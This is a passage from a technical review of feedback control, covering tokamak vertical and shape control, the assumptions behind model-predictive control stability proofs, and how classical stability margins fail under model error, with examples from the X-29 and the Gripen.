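Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, used these measures to choose hardware for SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems was then building. They computed growth rates for families of equilibria around the planned operating point. The rates there stay below about 70 per second, though they exceed 100 in some plasmas that might occur during shutdown. Multiplying 70 per second by the wall time of about 45 milliseconds gives about 3, twice CENTAUR's target. Nelson and colleagues still consider this well within the range that existing machines control, and SPARC will have fast coils inside its vessel.

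Their simulated controller is again a proportional-derivative law, with a 0.2-millisecond filter on the measurements and a further 0.3 milliseconds of delay. The largest displacement it can correct, ΔZmax, is about 3.5 cm, or 6 to 7 per cent of the minor radius. They expect disturbances mostly below 3 per cent, with 5 per cent possible if several coincide. They write that stable operation is "likely (though not guaranteed)" when ΔZmax exceeds the largest expected disturbance. Nonlinear simulations of a few cases agreed with the linear result to within 10 per cent. All the simulations give the controller the true plasma position, so sensor error is accounted for only in the assumed size of the disturbances.

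A plasma can also touch the wall on its way back to the midplane, which SPARC's wall materials could not withstand at full power. Nelson and colleagues therefore used a stricter test to set the power supply's limits. They displaced every equilibrium in a family by 5 per cent of the minor radius and counted it as recovered only if it returned to the midplane and stayed at least 1 cm from the wall. With a coil current limit of 15 kA, the plasmas with the fastest-growing instability were lost, but with 20 kA all of them recovered. A supply of 300 V was enough at the assumed filter time, but a filter five times slower required about 450 V.

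The study also shows that the growth rate alone can be misleading. Removing the steel stabilising plates from the model raised the growth rate from 73 to 91 per second, but after the same disturbance the plasma strayed only slightly further and returned slightly sooner. The plates had been shielding the plasma from the control coils, so the coils' field reached it faster without them. SPARC's final design leaves the plates out.

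ARC, a planned power plant, has the opposite combination of slow growth and weak control. Its design places every coil outside the vessel and the surrounding blanket. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, simulated it with growth rates of 1.8 to 11.2 per second. They argue that a plasma can be exactly at its target height while its growth rate rises to a dangerous level, so their controller regulates the growth rate as well as the position. A neural network estimates the growth rate and how each coil would change it. Every millisecond, an optimiser, rather than the network, uses these estimates to choose coil voltages within the limits of the power supplies. The method is similar to model-predictive control but looks only one step ahead.

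Of 24 simulated cases, 12 met all the targets. Kumar and colleagues count another 8 as marginal and 4 as failures, but their case-by-case results list 7 marginal and 5 failed, because their count of failures leaves out a run with a severely reduced voltage limit. Even at the full 500 volts, the controller lost the most elongated plasma with a peaked current profile, whose instability grew at 11.2 per second. Perhaps the most useful result is that combining a 200-volt limit with a 1-millisecond measurement delay led to loss of control, although the lower limit alone was marginal and the delay alone passed. A designer who specifies the supply and the sensors separately would miss this, much as testing the satellite one loop at a time missed its weakness. Nobody has run the controller on a tokamak. The simulated voltages and time constants are representative values, not ARC's engineering figures,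 so the results show where this kind of controller works but do not qualify any hardware.

### Controlling the shape

Besides controlling the plasma's position, the controller has to keep its edge on a chosen outline, close to the wall but not touching it. In many plasmas the outline includes an X-point, where the magnetic field's component in the plane of the cross-section is zero and the boundary crosses itself.

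The plasma boundary is a contour of constant magnetic flux. In isoflux control, the engineer marks control points along the desired boundary, and the controller drives the flux at each point to equal the flux at the X-point. When all the values match, the boundary passes through all the points. Gap control instead measures the distance from the boundary to each point. Distances are easier to picture, but unlike flux, they do not depend linearly on the coil currents. Converting a flux error into a distance requires dividing by the local flux gradient, which is close to zero near an X-point, so small flux errors there become very large distance errors. Wai and colleagues recommend working in flux because a linear controller then remains valid over a wider range.

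Typically, 10 to 20 coils control the plasma's position and shape, and each coil moves several parts of the boundary. Designers usually compute a matrix that links coil currents to flux errors, then invert it approximately to find which combination of currents corrects each error. The controller then applies simple feedback to each combination.

The shape loop can disturb the vertical loop. To raise an elongated plasma, the current in the upper NSTX-U coil has to increase first and then settle below its starting value. A matrix computed from steady states contains only the final decrease, so the shape controller initially pushes the wrong way. Many NSTX-U discharges oscillated vertically, and Wai and colleagues reproduced a similar oscillation in simulation with the original controller, including swings of 3.5 cm, though at a different frequency. They then penalised the shape controller heavily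 for using upper and lower coils in opposite directions, leaving vertical motion to the vertical loop, and this eliminated the oscillation in simulation.

Loops for the plasma's radial position and its current interfere in the same way. In the tutorial's first design, each loop performed well alone, but the plasma oscillated badly when both were closed. Adding derivative terms fixed this and raised the phase margin from 50 to 92 degrees.

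H-infinity design should suit this problem because it treats all the channels at once. *Robust control design for multi-input multi-output plasma shape control on EAST tokamak* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) applies it to EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei. EAST's routine isoflux controller uses separate proportional-integral-derivative loops, which work for most discharges but poorly for complicated shapes. The new design starts from a linear model in which the plasma moves as a rigid body, a simplification that tends to underestimate the growth rate. The model has 9 outputs, and its inputs are 12 power supplies that respond with a lag of 3.3 milliseconds. The method first uses weights to set how strongly the loop should act at each frequency. It then writes the plant as a ratio of two stable systems and searches for a controller that tolerates large errors in both.

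In simulation, the controller follows step commands with little interference between channels, even when some power supplies reach their voltage limits. Liu and colleagues describe its stability margins as good but give no number, although an H-infinity calculation produces one. They tested the controller on the same model they used to design it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real plasma that differs from that model.

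Pesamosca, Felici and colleagues, in *Model-based frequency decoupled control of plasma shape and position*, kept the layout of the existing vertical controller on the TCV tokamak and retuned it with a form of H-infinity optimisation for controllers of fixed structure. The controller uses one combination of coils on slow timescales and another on fast ones, with a separate term for the coils inside the vessel. They constrained the optimisation to limit how strongly noise affects the coil voltages and currents. In real discharges, on a plasma with a growth rate of 1,000 per second, the vertical oscillations became smaller with the retuned controller. Pesamosca and colleagues take this as a sign of larger stability margins, which is plausible, but they did not measure the margins. They had tested their accompanying shape controller only in simulation.

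*An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization* (Cruz, Moret and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier controller that was also tested on TCV. The team reduced a 52nd-order rigid-plasma model to second order and computed the switching rule that returns the plasma to position in the shortest time, by pushing hard one way and then the other. In simulation, always pushing at full strength caused large oscillations, so they scaled the push to the disturbance. In a pair of discharges in which the elongation rose steadily from 0.5 seconds, the standard controller lost the plasma at about 0.65 seconds and the new one at about 0.8. The new controller therefore did better near the limit of control, though this is only one comparison.

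Simple vertical-position loops remain in routine use. Xing and colleagues report that the existing loop on EXL-50U controls position to within millimetres in plasmas that rest against the wall, but leaves oscillations of about 5 cm in plasmas with an X-point. In the TCV experiments in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), a learned controller handles the shape while a 10 kHz emulation of the older controller still stabilises the vertical position.

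### From linear margins to a real discharge

"Certified" means less for these controllers than it did in the first section. A phase margin is exact for a linear model of one equilibrium. During a discharge the plasma passes through many equilibria, and a loop that is stable with the plant frozen at each one can still be unstable while the plant changes. The usual defence is that the plasma changes slowly compared with the vertical loop, which is reasonable during steady operation but weaker when a sudden instability redistributes the current within about a millisecond. Nonlinear simulation covers such events only for the cases and disturbances that someone chose to include. None of these designs has a proven region of attraction for the nonlinear plasma equations. The controllers that ran on TCV have also been tested on real plasma, in a limited number of discharges.

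## What does the stability theory of model-predictive control assume, and what do engineers run?

Gain, phase and disk margins apply to deviations small enough that no actuator reaches its limit. Model-predictive control (MPC) accounts for these limits directly. At each sampling instant, the controller starts from the current state and uses a model to find the sequence of N inputs that minimises a cost function while respecting the limits. It applies only the first input, then measures again and repeats the calculation. N is the horizon, which moves forward with every sample, so engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

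The resulting policy is usually nonlinear, so the Nyquist criterion cannot establish its stability for large deviations. The theory instead uses a Lyapunov function and requires features of the optimisation problem that controllers in use often lack.

### Why optimal plans can produce an unstable loop

A sampled version of the one-line plant shows the difficulty:

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

Here x⁺ is the state one sample later. Without control, the state grows by half at every step. The limit on u again bounds the region of attraction, this time to |x| < 2.

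Let the stage cost be x² + ru², where r is the weight on control effort. With a horizon of one step, the controller minimises this cost for the current x. The input can change only later states, which the cost leaves out, so the best input is zero. The same is true at every later step, so the state of an unstable system grows without limit even though every input is optimal.

A longer horizon helps, but the length needed depends on r. With r = 1, two steps are enough, and small deviations shrink to 0.75 times their size at each step. With r = 10, small deviations still grow by a factor of 1.36 per step with a horizon of two and by 1.15 with a horizon of three. With a horizon of four, they shrink to 0.92 times their size at each step. When the objective penalizes effort heavily and the horizon is short, the optimal plan always lets the state grow a little and leaves the correction until after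 the plan ends.

### The stability proof

The standard remedy is to add conditions on where the plan ends. Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, set out the argument in the form that most later work follows. It needs a terminal set around the target, in which every plan must end, and a simple local controller κ that keeps the state in that set without exceeding any limit. It also needs a terminal cost F, which the optimiser adds to the cost of the plan. Inside the terminal set, F must satisfy

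F(x⁺) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ(x))

where ℓ is the cost of one step and x⁺ is the state that follows when κ acts. F is then at least as large as all the costs still to come if κ took over for good. The proof has four steps.

1. At state x, the optimiser finds a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that ends in the terminal set. The controller applies u₀, and the plant moves to the state x₁ that the model predicted.
2. At x₁ a valid plan certainly exists: the unused inputs u₁, …, u_{N−1}, followed by one move of κ. So if the first optimisation has a solution, every later one has too. This property is recursive feasibility.
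3. The plan in step 2 costs less than the original one by at least ℓ(x, u₀). It no longer includes the first step, and the condition on F pays for the extra step at the end.
4. The optimiser returns a plan that is at least as cheap. The optimal cost V therefore satisfies V(x₁) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u₀).

V falls at every step until the state reaches the target, so V is a Lyapunov function, provided that it is also small near the target. The closed loop returns to the target from every state for which the first optimisation has a solution.

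The simplest terminal set is the target itself, so every plan must bring the state to exactly zero in N steps. In the example, this is possible when |x| is at most 2(1 − (2/3)^N), which is 0.67, 1.11, 1.41 and 1.61 for horizons of one to four steps and approaches 2 as N grows. With N = 2, r = 1 and x = 1, the best plan is to push by −1 and then by −0.75, at a total cost of 2.81. The first step accounts for 2 of this total and brings the state to 0.5. From there, the rest of the old plan would add 0.81, but the optimiser finds a new plan with a cost of 0.68.

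A larger terminal set allows shorter horizons. For r = 1, the LQR law is u = −1.087x, which stays within the limit when |x| is below 0.92. If the plan only has to end in that interval, with the LQR cost as F, the controller can start from as far out as 1.28, 1.52 or 1.68 with horizons of one, two or three steps, respectively.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on all of the following:

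- The model predicts the next state exactly, and no disturbance acts.
- The controller knows the full state.
- Neither the computation nor the hardware adds a delay that the model leaves out.
- A valid plan exists at the start.
- At every later step, the solver returns a valid plan that costs no more than the one in step 2.
- The terminal set, the terminal cost and κ satisfy the conditions above.

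The solver can start from the plan in step 2, improve it for as long as time allows and stop; it does not have to find the global optimum. The textbook *Model Predictive Control* by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) includes a form of this suboptimal MPC that is provably robust and practical even when the optimisation has many local minima. When the solver stops, however, its plan must satisfy the limits and the terminal condition, which many fast algorithms satisfy only approximately.

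Delay is a more serious problem. Near zero, the MPC law with the LQR terminal cost is the same as the LQR law. If each command takes effect one sample late, the example becomes x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − 1.087x(k−1), which oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 4 per cent per step. An engineer who knows about the delay can include the command in transit as an extra state, and the proof then applies to the delayed system.

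The first step of the proof fails when the controller estimates the state, because the plan starts from a slightly wrong estimate and the plant does not arrive where the model predicted. Rawlings and colleagues treat this error as a bounded disturbance and tighten the constraints to leave room for it.

The proof also gives no gain or phase margin. Engineers can still calculate these margins for small deviations, where no limit is active, because an MPC controller with a linear model and a quadratic cost is then linear. In the example with r = 1, the loop stays stable when the gain is multiplied by any factor between 0.46 and 2.3. Continuous-time LQR would tolerate any increase in gain, so the upper limit of 2.3 is a result of sampling.

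### Long horizons, tubes and zero robustness

A sufficiently long horizon makes the terminal conditions unnecessary. With r = 10, four steps and no terminal conditions, the controller in the example brings back every state between −2 and 2. Requiring the plan to reach zero in four steps would exclude everything beyond 1.61. The general theory assumes that the optimal cost, over any horizon, is at most γ times the lowest possible cost of the current step. The loop is then stable if

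N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

For small deviations in the example, γ is 14.2 and the formula requires a horizon of 38 steps, although four are enough. Sharper versions use a separate bound for each horizon length. Every version needs a bound for the actual plant, which is hard to find when the plant is nonlinear and has many states.

Tube MPC deals with disturbances. Suppose an unknown disturbance of up to 0.2 adds to the state at every step. The controller plans a path z for an undisturbed copy of the plant and adds a correction of −1.5(x − z) to the planned input. The correction cancels the effect of all earlier disturbances, so the real state stays within 0.2 of the planned one, inside a "tube" around the path. The correction can use up to 0.3 of the actuator's range, which leaves 0.7 for the plan. The plan can then start anywhere within 1.4 of zero, and the real state anywhere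 within 1.6. No controller could guarantee more, because at 1.6 the growth and the worst disturbance together equal the largest push. The guarantee is weaker at the target, since the state only ends up near zero. Allgöwer (2010), in *Model Predictive Control*, covers the corresponding problem for nonlinear plants with bounded disturbances, where finding a suitable tube is much harder.

Ordinary MPC often tolerates small disturbances without a tube. If the optimal cost V changes continuously with the state, a small disturbance raises it only slightly, and the decrease at each step outweighs the rise. But Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) showed in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* that some MPC controllers that meet every condition of the stability proof have no robustness. In these cases V jumps at certain states, and an arbitrarily small disturbance can move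 the plant across a jump to a state where V is much higher. Repeated disturbances of this kind cancel the decrease that the proof relies on. The state then stays far from the target indefinitely, even though the optimiser finds a valid plan every time.

According to *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), the tolerated disturbance can be zero when a nonlinear problem has limits on the state, or terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. With the linear models common in practice and convex constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each voltage, it is not zero, though it may still be too small to be useful. Not every jump destroys robustness. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) analyses when robustness survives, including for solvers that stop early.

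### What engineers run

MPC became established in oil refineries and chemical plants, which had more than 2,000 MPC installations by around 2000. Most of these plants settle without control. Engineers there commonly choose a horizon longer than the settling time, leave out the terminal set, and judge the tuning by simulation and cautious trials on the plant. This is reasonable for a stable plant, because a horizon that long includes nearly all the future cost. The argument is weaker for an unstable plant, such as an elongated plasma.

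Engineers also soften constraints. If a disturbance pushes a temperature or a coil current past a hard limit, there may be no valid plan, which leaves the controller with no command to send. A soft limit lets the plan exceed the bound at a penalty, so the optimiser can always find a plan, but the bound is no longer guaranteed. The early ITER prototype in Gerkšič's *Fast Model Predictive Control for Magnetic Plasma Control* (2015) softens a 4 kA limit on coil currents. Gerkšič also explains that solvers have to stop early because computation takes longest near the constraints, where the answer matters most, and the proven upper bounds on computing time are far above the typical times. The project planned to assess robustness by simulating a set of plasma models, and listed robust MPC only as a possible extra.

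#### MPC for unstable plasma modes

Explicit MPC avoids the solver problem by solving the optimisation in advance for every state and storing the result as a table of regions, each with its own linear formula. For the one-line plant with the LQR terminal cost and a long enough horizon, the table has three entries: u = −1.087x in the middle, and full push in opposite directions on either side. The number of regions grows rapidly with more state variables and a longer horizon.

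Gerkšič and de Tommasi (2013), in *Vertical stabilization of ITER plasma using explicit model predictive control*, applied the method to ITER's vertical instability. Their controller combines coils inside the vessel, which can overheat, with superconducting coils outside it. It uses constrained linear-quadratic control, which is MPC with an LQR terminal cost. The stability proof covers this formulation when the model is linear, the state is known, and the plan ends in a region where the LQR law respects the limits. The evidence that the controller stabilizes the plasma itself comes from simulation, as Kumar and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

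*Model predictive control of resistive wall mode for ITER* (Gerkšič, Pregelj and Ariola, 2020) treats a related instability whose model has too many states for a lookup table. The resistive wall mode is a helical deformation of the plasma, which the vessel wall slows as it does vertical drift. In the ITER case studied, it grows at a rate of about 19 per second. The controller drives 27 coils and uses a 50-state reduction of a 6,294-state model. Every 0.75 milliseconds, it solves an optimization problem with an LQR terminal cost but no terminal set.

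The missing set mattered in a simulation by Gerkšič and colleagues, who lowered the voltage limit from 144 to 34 volts to study behaviour near the limit and started from a large disturbance. The coils stayed at their limits for more than twice the 0.06-second horizon. Early plans therefore ended in states where the LQR law would still have exceeded the limits, so the condition on F failed and the proof did not apply. The loop was nevertheless stable, and it suppressed the disturbance in 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for an LQR controller with estimated states and clipped voltages. Much of that difference arose because the LQR controller's estimator assumed that the coils received the full commanded voltage. Correcting this reduced its time to 0.20 seconds. MPC could recover from an area of starting states 7 per cent larger than the corrected LQR controller could.

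In the same simulations, the model error the loop could tolerate depended on the size of the disturbance. Without the voltage limit, the loop remained stable up to a growth rate of 31 per second, about 60 per cent above the design value. With the 34-volt limit and the large disturbance, it recovered at 20 per second but became unstable at a slightly higher rate.

#### MPC for plasma shape

When MPC controls plasma shape, a separate, faster loop usually handles the vertical instability. In *Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak*, Lu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested a controller of this kind for plasma current and shape on a nonlinear plasma simulator. The controller predicts 15 milliseconds ahead with a 40-state linear model and limits nine coil voltages. Its cost function weights the final error separately, but it has no terminal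 set, and the optimiser treats the estimated state as the true one. The paper gives no stability proof.

In the nominal case, MPC kept the boundary error to 16.4 mm, against 16.8 mm for LQR and 22.3 mm for a conventional proportional-integral-derivative controller. In a run with measurement noise, the conventional controller lost the plasma but the other two did not. In another test, the plasma started against a limiter, although all the controllers had been designed for a plasma with an X-point. MPC did worse than LQR on all three error measures in this test, with a current error of 3.6 kA against 1.9 kA. Both controllers used the same model and state estimates, so MPC's explicit handling of voltage limits did not make the loop more tolerant of model error in this test. One run per condition is not enough to determine which method is more robust.

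The optimiser usually finished in less than half the 1-millisecond sampling period. Of 2,500 optimisations, 7 took longer than the full period, and the slowest took 2.8 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues also simulated a 1-millisecond delay, which did no harm, but they left the vertical loop out of that test.

Mele, Topalova and colleagues (2025), in *First experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak*, ran MPC on a real plasma in TCV. The machine's existing controller ran 10,000 times a second and stabilised the plasma's vertical position. Every 2 milliseconds, MPC adjusted that controller's targets to correct the shape. Its prediction model included the existing controller, so the plant it controlled was already stabilised. MPC planned 15 steps ahead but allowed changes in only the first three. It enforced limits on 16 coil currents and used no terminal set. The team capped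 the solver at 15 iterations. The slowest solution in tests on random problems of the same size took 0.48 milliseconds, but this is not a proven upper bound.

In the reported discharge, the shape errors settled in less than 0.1 seconds, as in simulation. But the real plasma continued to oscillate slightly, which it had not done in simulation. Mele and colleagues suspect an interaction with the vertical controller and suggest keeping more states in the model. If they are right, the cause is the kind of model error that the stability proof assumes is absent, and it affected the vertical control loop, the one loop that must not fail. The experiment shows that MPC can run in real time on a tokamak and control the shape of one plasma. It doesn't yet show that MPC can handle current limits there, because they tested the controller at those limits only in simulation.

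## How much protection does a classical guarantee give when the model is wrong?

A classical guarantee covers only machines inside its uncertainty set, and even a small error in one number can put a machine outside that set.

### A wrong growth rate

In the running example, the engineer sets k = 2a for a plant with a modelled growth rate of a. Suppose the gain stays at 2a but the plant's true growth rate is higher than a.

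| True growth rate | Phase margin | Disk margin | Delay margin | Decay rate of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, as modelled | 60° | 0.67 | 0.605/a | a |
| 1.5a | 41° | 0.29 | 0.546/a | 0.5a |
| 1.75a | 29° | 0.13 | 0.522/a | 0.25a |
| 2a | 0° | 0 | none | 0 |

The loop reaches its stability limit at 2a. The delay margin barely indicates that this limit is near, because it stays above 0.5/a until the loop loses stability.

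Errors of this size occur in tokamak models. Rigid plasma models let the plasma shift but not redistribute its current, and according to Wai and colleagues, they underestimate the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A controller with k = 2a, designed on such a model, would have a true phase margin of 41 degrees if the factor were 1.5, and would fail to stabilize the plasma if it were 2.

An engineer who knows about the bias can allow for it by choosing k = 4a. If the true growth rate is 2a, the phase margin is then 60 degrees, but the delay margin is about 0.30/a, half the original figure.

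The earlier small-gain test covers any stable relative error below 50 per cent. It does not cover an error in the growth rate, because that makes the relative error unstable. If the engineer instead treats the error as an unknown amount added to the modelled growth rate a, the small-gain theorem proves stability for every growth rate between 0 and 2a.

A more detailed model does not always make a better controller. Wai and colleagues compared ways of predicting how the magnetic flux in NSTX-U responds to a change in one coil current. Their reference was the full dynamic response of a nonrigid plasma, with the vertical and coil-current loops closed. A static map that ignored the plasma agreed closely with this reference, while a static map from the same nonrigid model got the sign wrong for some features of the boundary. They suspect the close agreement arises because currents in the vessel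 damp the plasma's motion, but say it may be a coincidence.

### A wrong model in MPC

The sampled plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with a push of at most 1 in either direction, shows the same problem for model-predictive control. From x = 1.8, applying the full push at each step takes the modelled state to 1.7, 1.55, 1.33 and eventually zero. If the true factor is 1.6, the same pushes take the state to 1.88, 2.01, 2.21, and it keeps growing without limit. No controller could prevent this, because the true plant's region of attraction ends at 1.67.

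Suppose every plan must reach zero within six steps. A valid plan exists at 1.8, so by recursive feasibility one should exist at every later step. But the real plant moves to 1.88 or higher, and no plan that starts above 1.82 can reach zero in six steps, so the second optimisation has no solution.

Trials with small disturbances would not have revealed the problem, because near zero the LQR law settles both the model and the real plant quickly. Each step shrinks a deviation to 0.41 times its size on the model and 0.51 times on the real plant. Tokamaks have a similar problem. In the simple model with a ramping coil push, the recoverable displacement might be calculated as a robust 10 per cent of the minor radius. If the true growth rate is twice the modelled one, the correct figure is at most 2.5 per cent, close to the level at which machines lose vertical control.

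### Estimated states and the LQG counterexample

LQR's margins depend on measuring every state. When sensors measure only some of them, engineers often add a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state by running a copy of the model alongside the plant and correcting the estimate whenever the predicted and measured outputs differ. The combination, called LQG control, minimises the expected cost if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian with known intensity. However, Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

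The proof is a counterexample with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a disturbance of intensity σ, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and m is the actuator gain, which is 1 in the model. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

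The closed loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is

1 + (1 − m) d f

and it becomes negative once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). Since d and f are never below 4, no choice of weights lets the loop tolerate an actuator more than about 6 per cent stronger than the model. With q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for gains between about 0.92 and 1.06 times nominal. With q = σ = 1000, an increase of 0.09 per cent destabilises it. The same LQR law with both states measured would tolerate any increase.

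Engineers at the time often raised q or σ as an informal way to make a loop less sensitive, but in this example that makes it more fragile. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise instead. If q = 1 and the filter is designed as if noise of intensity one million entered only through the actuator, the loop tolerates gains from 0.52 to about 6 times nominal. However, the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, and it passes more of the sensor noise to the actuator.

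Many LQG controllers have good margins. The counterexample shows only that optimality does not guarantee them, so an engineer has to calculate them for each design, including any tokamak controller that works from estimated states.

### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled lags

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, to cope with uncertainty in the plant's parameters. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers were stable for plants with unknown parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assume a known relative degree, the number of poles minus the number of zeros in the plant's transfer function. An extra lag in an actuator changes that number. The uncertainty set therefore allowed almost any parameter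 values but excluded lags that every physical plant has.

The test plant's transfer function was 2/(s + 1) multiplied by a well-damped pair of poles about 15 times faster. The controller's design assumed only the first part and left out the fast poles. The adaptive controller started with a feedback gain of 0.65. With fixed gains, this loop would be very robust, since it would stay stable as long as the feedback gain was set below about 17, or 26 times the starting value.

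In one simulation, the adaptive loop had a constant reference and a sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 0.5 on the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting, and after hundreds of seconds the loop still went unstable. The adaptation law integrates the product of the tracking error and the measured signal. Both contain the same sinusoid, and the average of their product is generally not zero, so the integral keeps growing. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and the delay varies as the inverse square of the disturbance's size. Rohrs and colleagues found such drift at every disturbance frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance.

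The journal printed a commentary in which Karl Johan Åström, co-author of *Feedback Systems*, gave a different explanation. A constant reference provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a curve of equally good values. Åström recommended using a slowly varying reference strong enough to determine both, or switching off the adaptation when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a suitable reference gives the loop some tolerance of unmodelled dynamics, but warned that the tolerance may be extremely small. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the original proofs left out something that practical adaptive controllers must handle.

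### Are optimal controllers fragile?

The controller can also differ from its design, for instance because a computer rounds its coefficients. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) examined controllers designed by modern robust and optimal methods, including H-infinity, and reported that "vanishingly small" changes in their coefficients destabilised the loop. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poor, and that a different optimisation criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points.

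In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio later recalculated the examples. The most extreme was a magnetic suspension controller that, by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, tolerated coefficient changes of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent. Their measure divides the size of the smallest destabilising change by the size of the whole list of coefficients. Here, that change consisted almost entirely of changing one coefficient of 1,468 by 1,179, or 80 per cent, but the ratio was tiny because another coefficient was nearly 10¹⁸. When every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the loop tolerates 6.6 per cent.

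Another example really was fragile. Its designer maximised the factor by which the gain could rise and achieved 3.5, but reducing the gain by less than 0.1 per cent destabilised the loop, and the phase margin was 0.17 degrees. An inaccurate calculation caused part of this fragility, but the corrected controller still tolerated a gain reduction of only 0.35 per cent. Moreira and Basilio instead minimised the peak of the sensitivity function. The resulting controller is simpler and tolerates gain factors from 0.75 to 1.5, phase shifts of 19 degrees, and changes of 14 per cent in its coefficients. Its sensitivity peak is 3, the lowest any controller can achieve on this plant, which has an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1.

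Makila was therefore right about the criterion, at least in this case, but Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning is still useful because an optimiser that maximises one margin can give up nearly all of another. They noted that fragility usually shows up as very poor gain and phase margins, so a routine check of the finished loop would catch it.

### Bode's integral

Some plants cannot have good margins with any controller. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, made this the subject of a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, which appeared in print as Stein (2003). The argument rests on an integral due to Hendrik Bode. If the loop gain falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, then

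∫ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable poles)

with the integral running over all positive frequencies. Feedback reduces disturbances where |S| is below one and amplifies them where it is above one. For a stable plant and controller the two areas cancel. For an unstable plant there is always more amplification than reduction. Stein likens the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt about but never get rid of it.

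This rule does not apply to the running example, where |S| is 1 at every frequency, because the loop gain falls off only as 1/ω. Any extra lag in the actuator would make the rule apply.

In principle, a designer could spread the amplification thinly over a very wide range of frequencies. In practice, the loop follows its design only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. All the amplification has to fit below it, so for a single growth rate p the peak of |S| is at least about

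exp(πp/Ω)

This explains why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. If a person can control up to about 12 radians per second, the lowest possible peak is 1.6 for a 3-metre stick and 4.5 for a 30-centimetre one. If the true growth rate p is twice the estimate, the lowest possible peak is squared. With Ω at ten times the estimated p, Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft, it rises from 1.37 to 1.87, and no retuning can lower it.

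Stein applied the calculation to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings and a growth rate of about 6 per second. With Ω at 40 radians per second and an allowance for reasonable performance, the peak is about 1.75. Stein could get a phase margin of at most 35 degrees from a loop of this shape, but the requirement was 45. Several design teams had argued for years over why they could not meet the requirement, and the aircraft flew only after it received an exemption.

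Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis against detailed NASA models of the X-29. The figure of 40 radians per second was about right, but Stein had attributed it to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that it came mainly from the actuators together with the control law, so Ω depends on the control law as well as the hardware. In one model, Ω was about 16 without a particular compensator and 40 with it. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft, and judged it useful for insight but too imprecise for setting design limits. The integral shows early that a requirement may be out of reach, but engineers still need a detailed model to calculate the margins.

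### Rate limits and the Gripen crashes

Actuators are limited in speed as well as in strength. If a command varies faster than a control surface can move, the surface follows late and with a smaller amplitude. For a sinusoidal command that requires 2.2 times the available speed, the lag is about 45 degrees and the effective gain falls by more than 40 per cent. The lag brings the control loop closer to instability. If the aircraft is unstable without control, the lower gain does too, because stabilizing it requires a minimum gain.

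The Saab JAS 39 Gripen is an unstable fighter. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and Stein attributes the crash to an unstable oscillation involving saturated actuators. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) states that the flight control system of such a fighter typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees, and that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces this margin.

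A phase margin of 45 degrees guarantees stability only for small movements. It doesn't cover an actuator that slows down as commands grow. In Stein's simulation of a rate-limited X-29, small steps produced a large but stable overshoot. Once the control surface reached its maximum speed, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. The real X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident despite its substandard margins. Meeting a margin requirement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safe flight, though a larger margin does leave more room for error.

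### Why engineers still rely on margins

Engineers can identify and check for the causes of the failures above: a wrong growth rate, a missing lag, a saturated actuator, or a badly chosen criterion. Several of these also produce warning signs before the loop fails. In the running example, deviations decay more slowly as the true growth rate approaches 2a, and a loop close to its delay limit rings.

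Margins also cover errors that nobody has listed, because the disk margin and the small-gain test apply to every stable error below a certain size, whatever its physical cause. The small-gain test flags the two 25-millisecond lags from the first section because the product of the relative error and |T| reaches 1.03 near 40 radians per second, above the limit of one. An engineer can bound the error from measurements without knowing what causes it.

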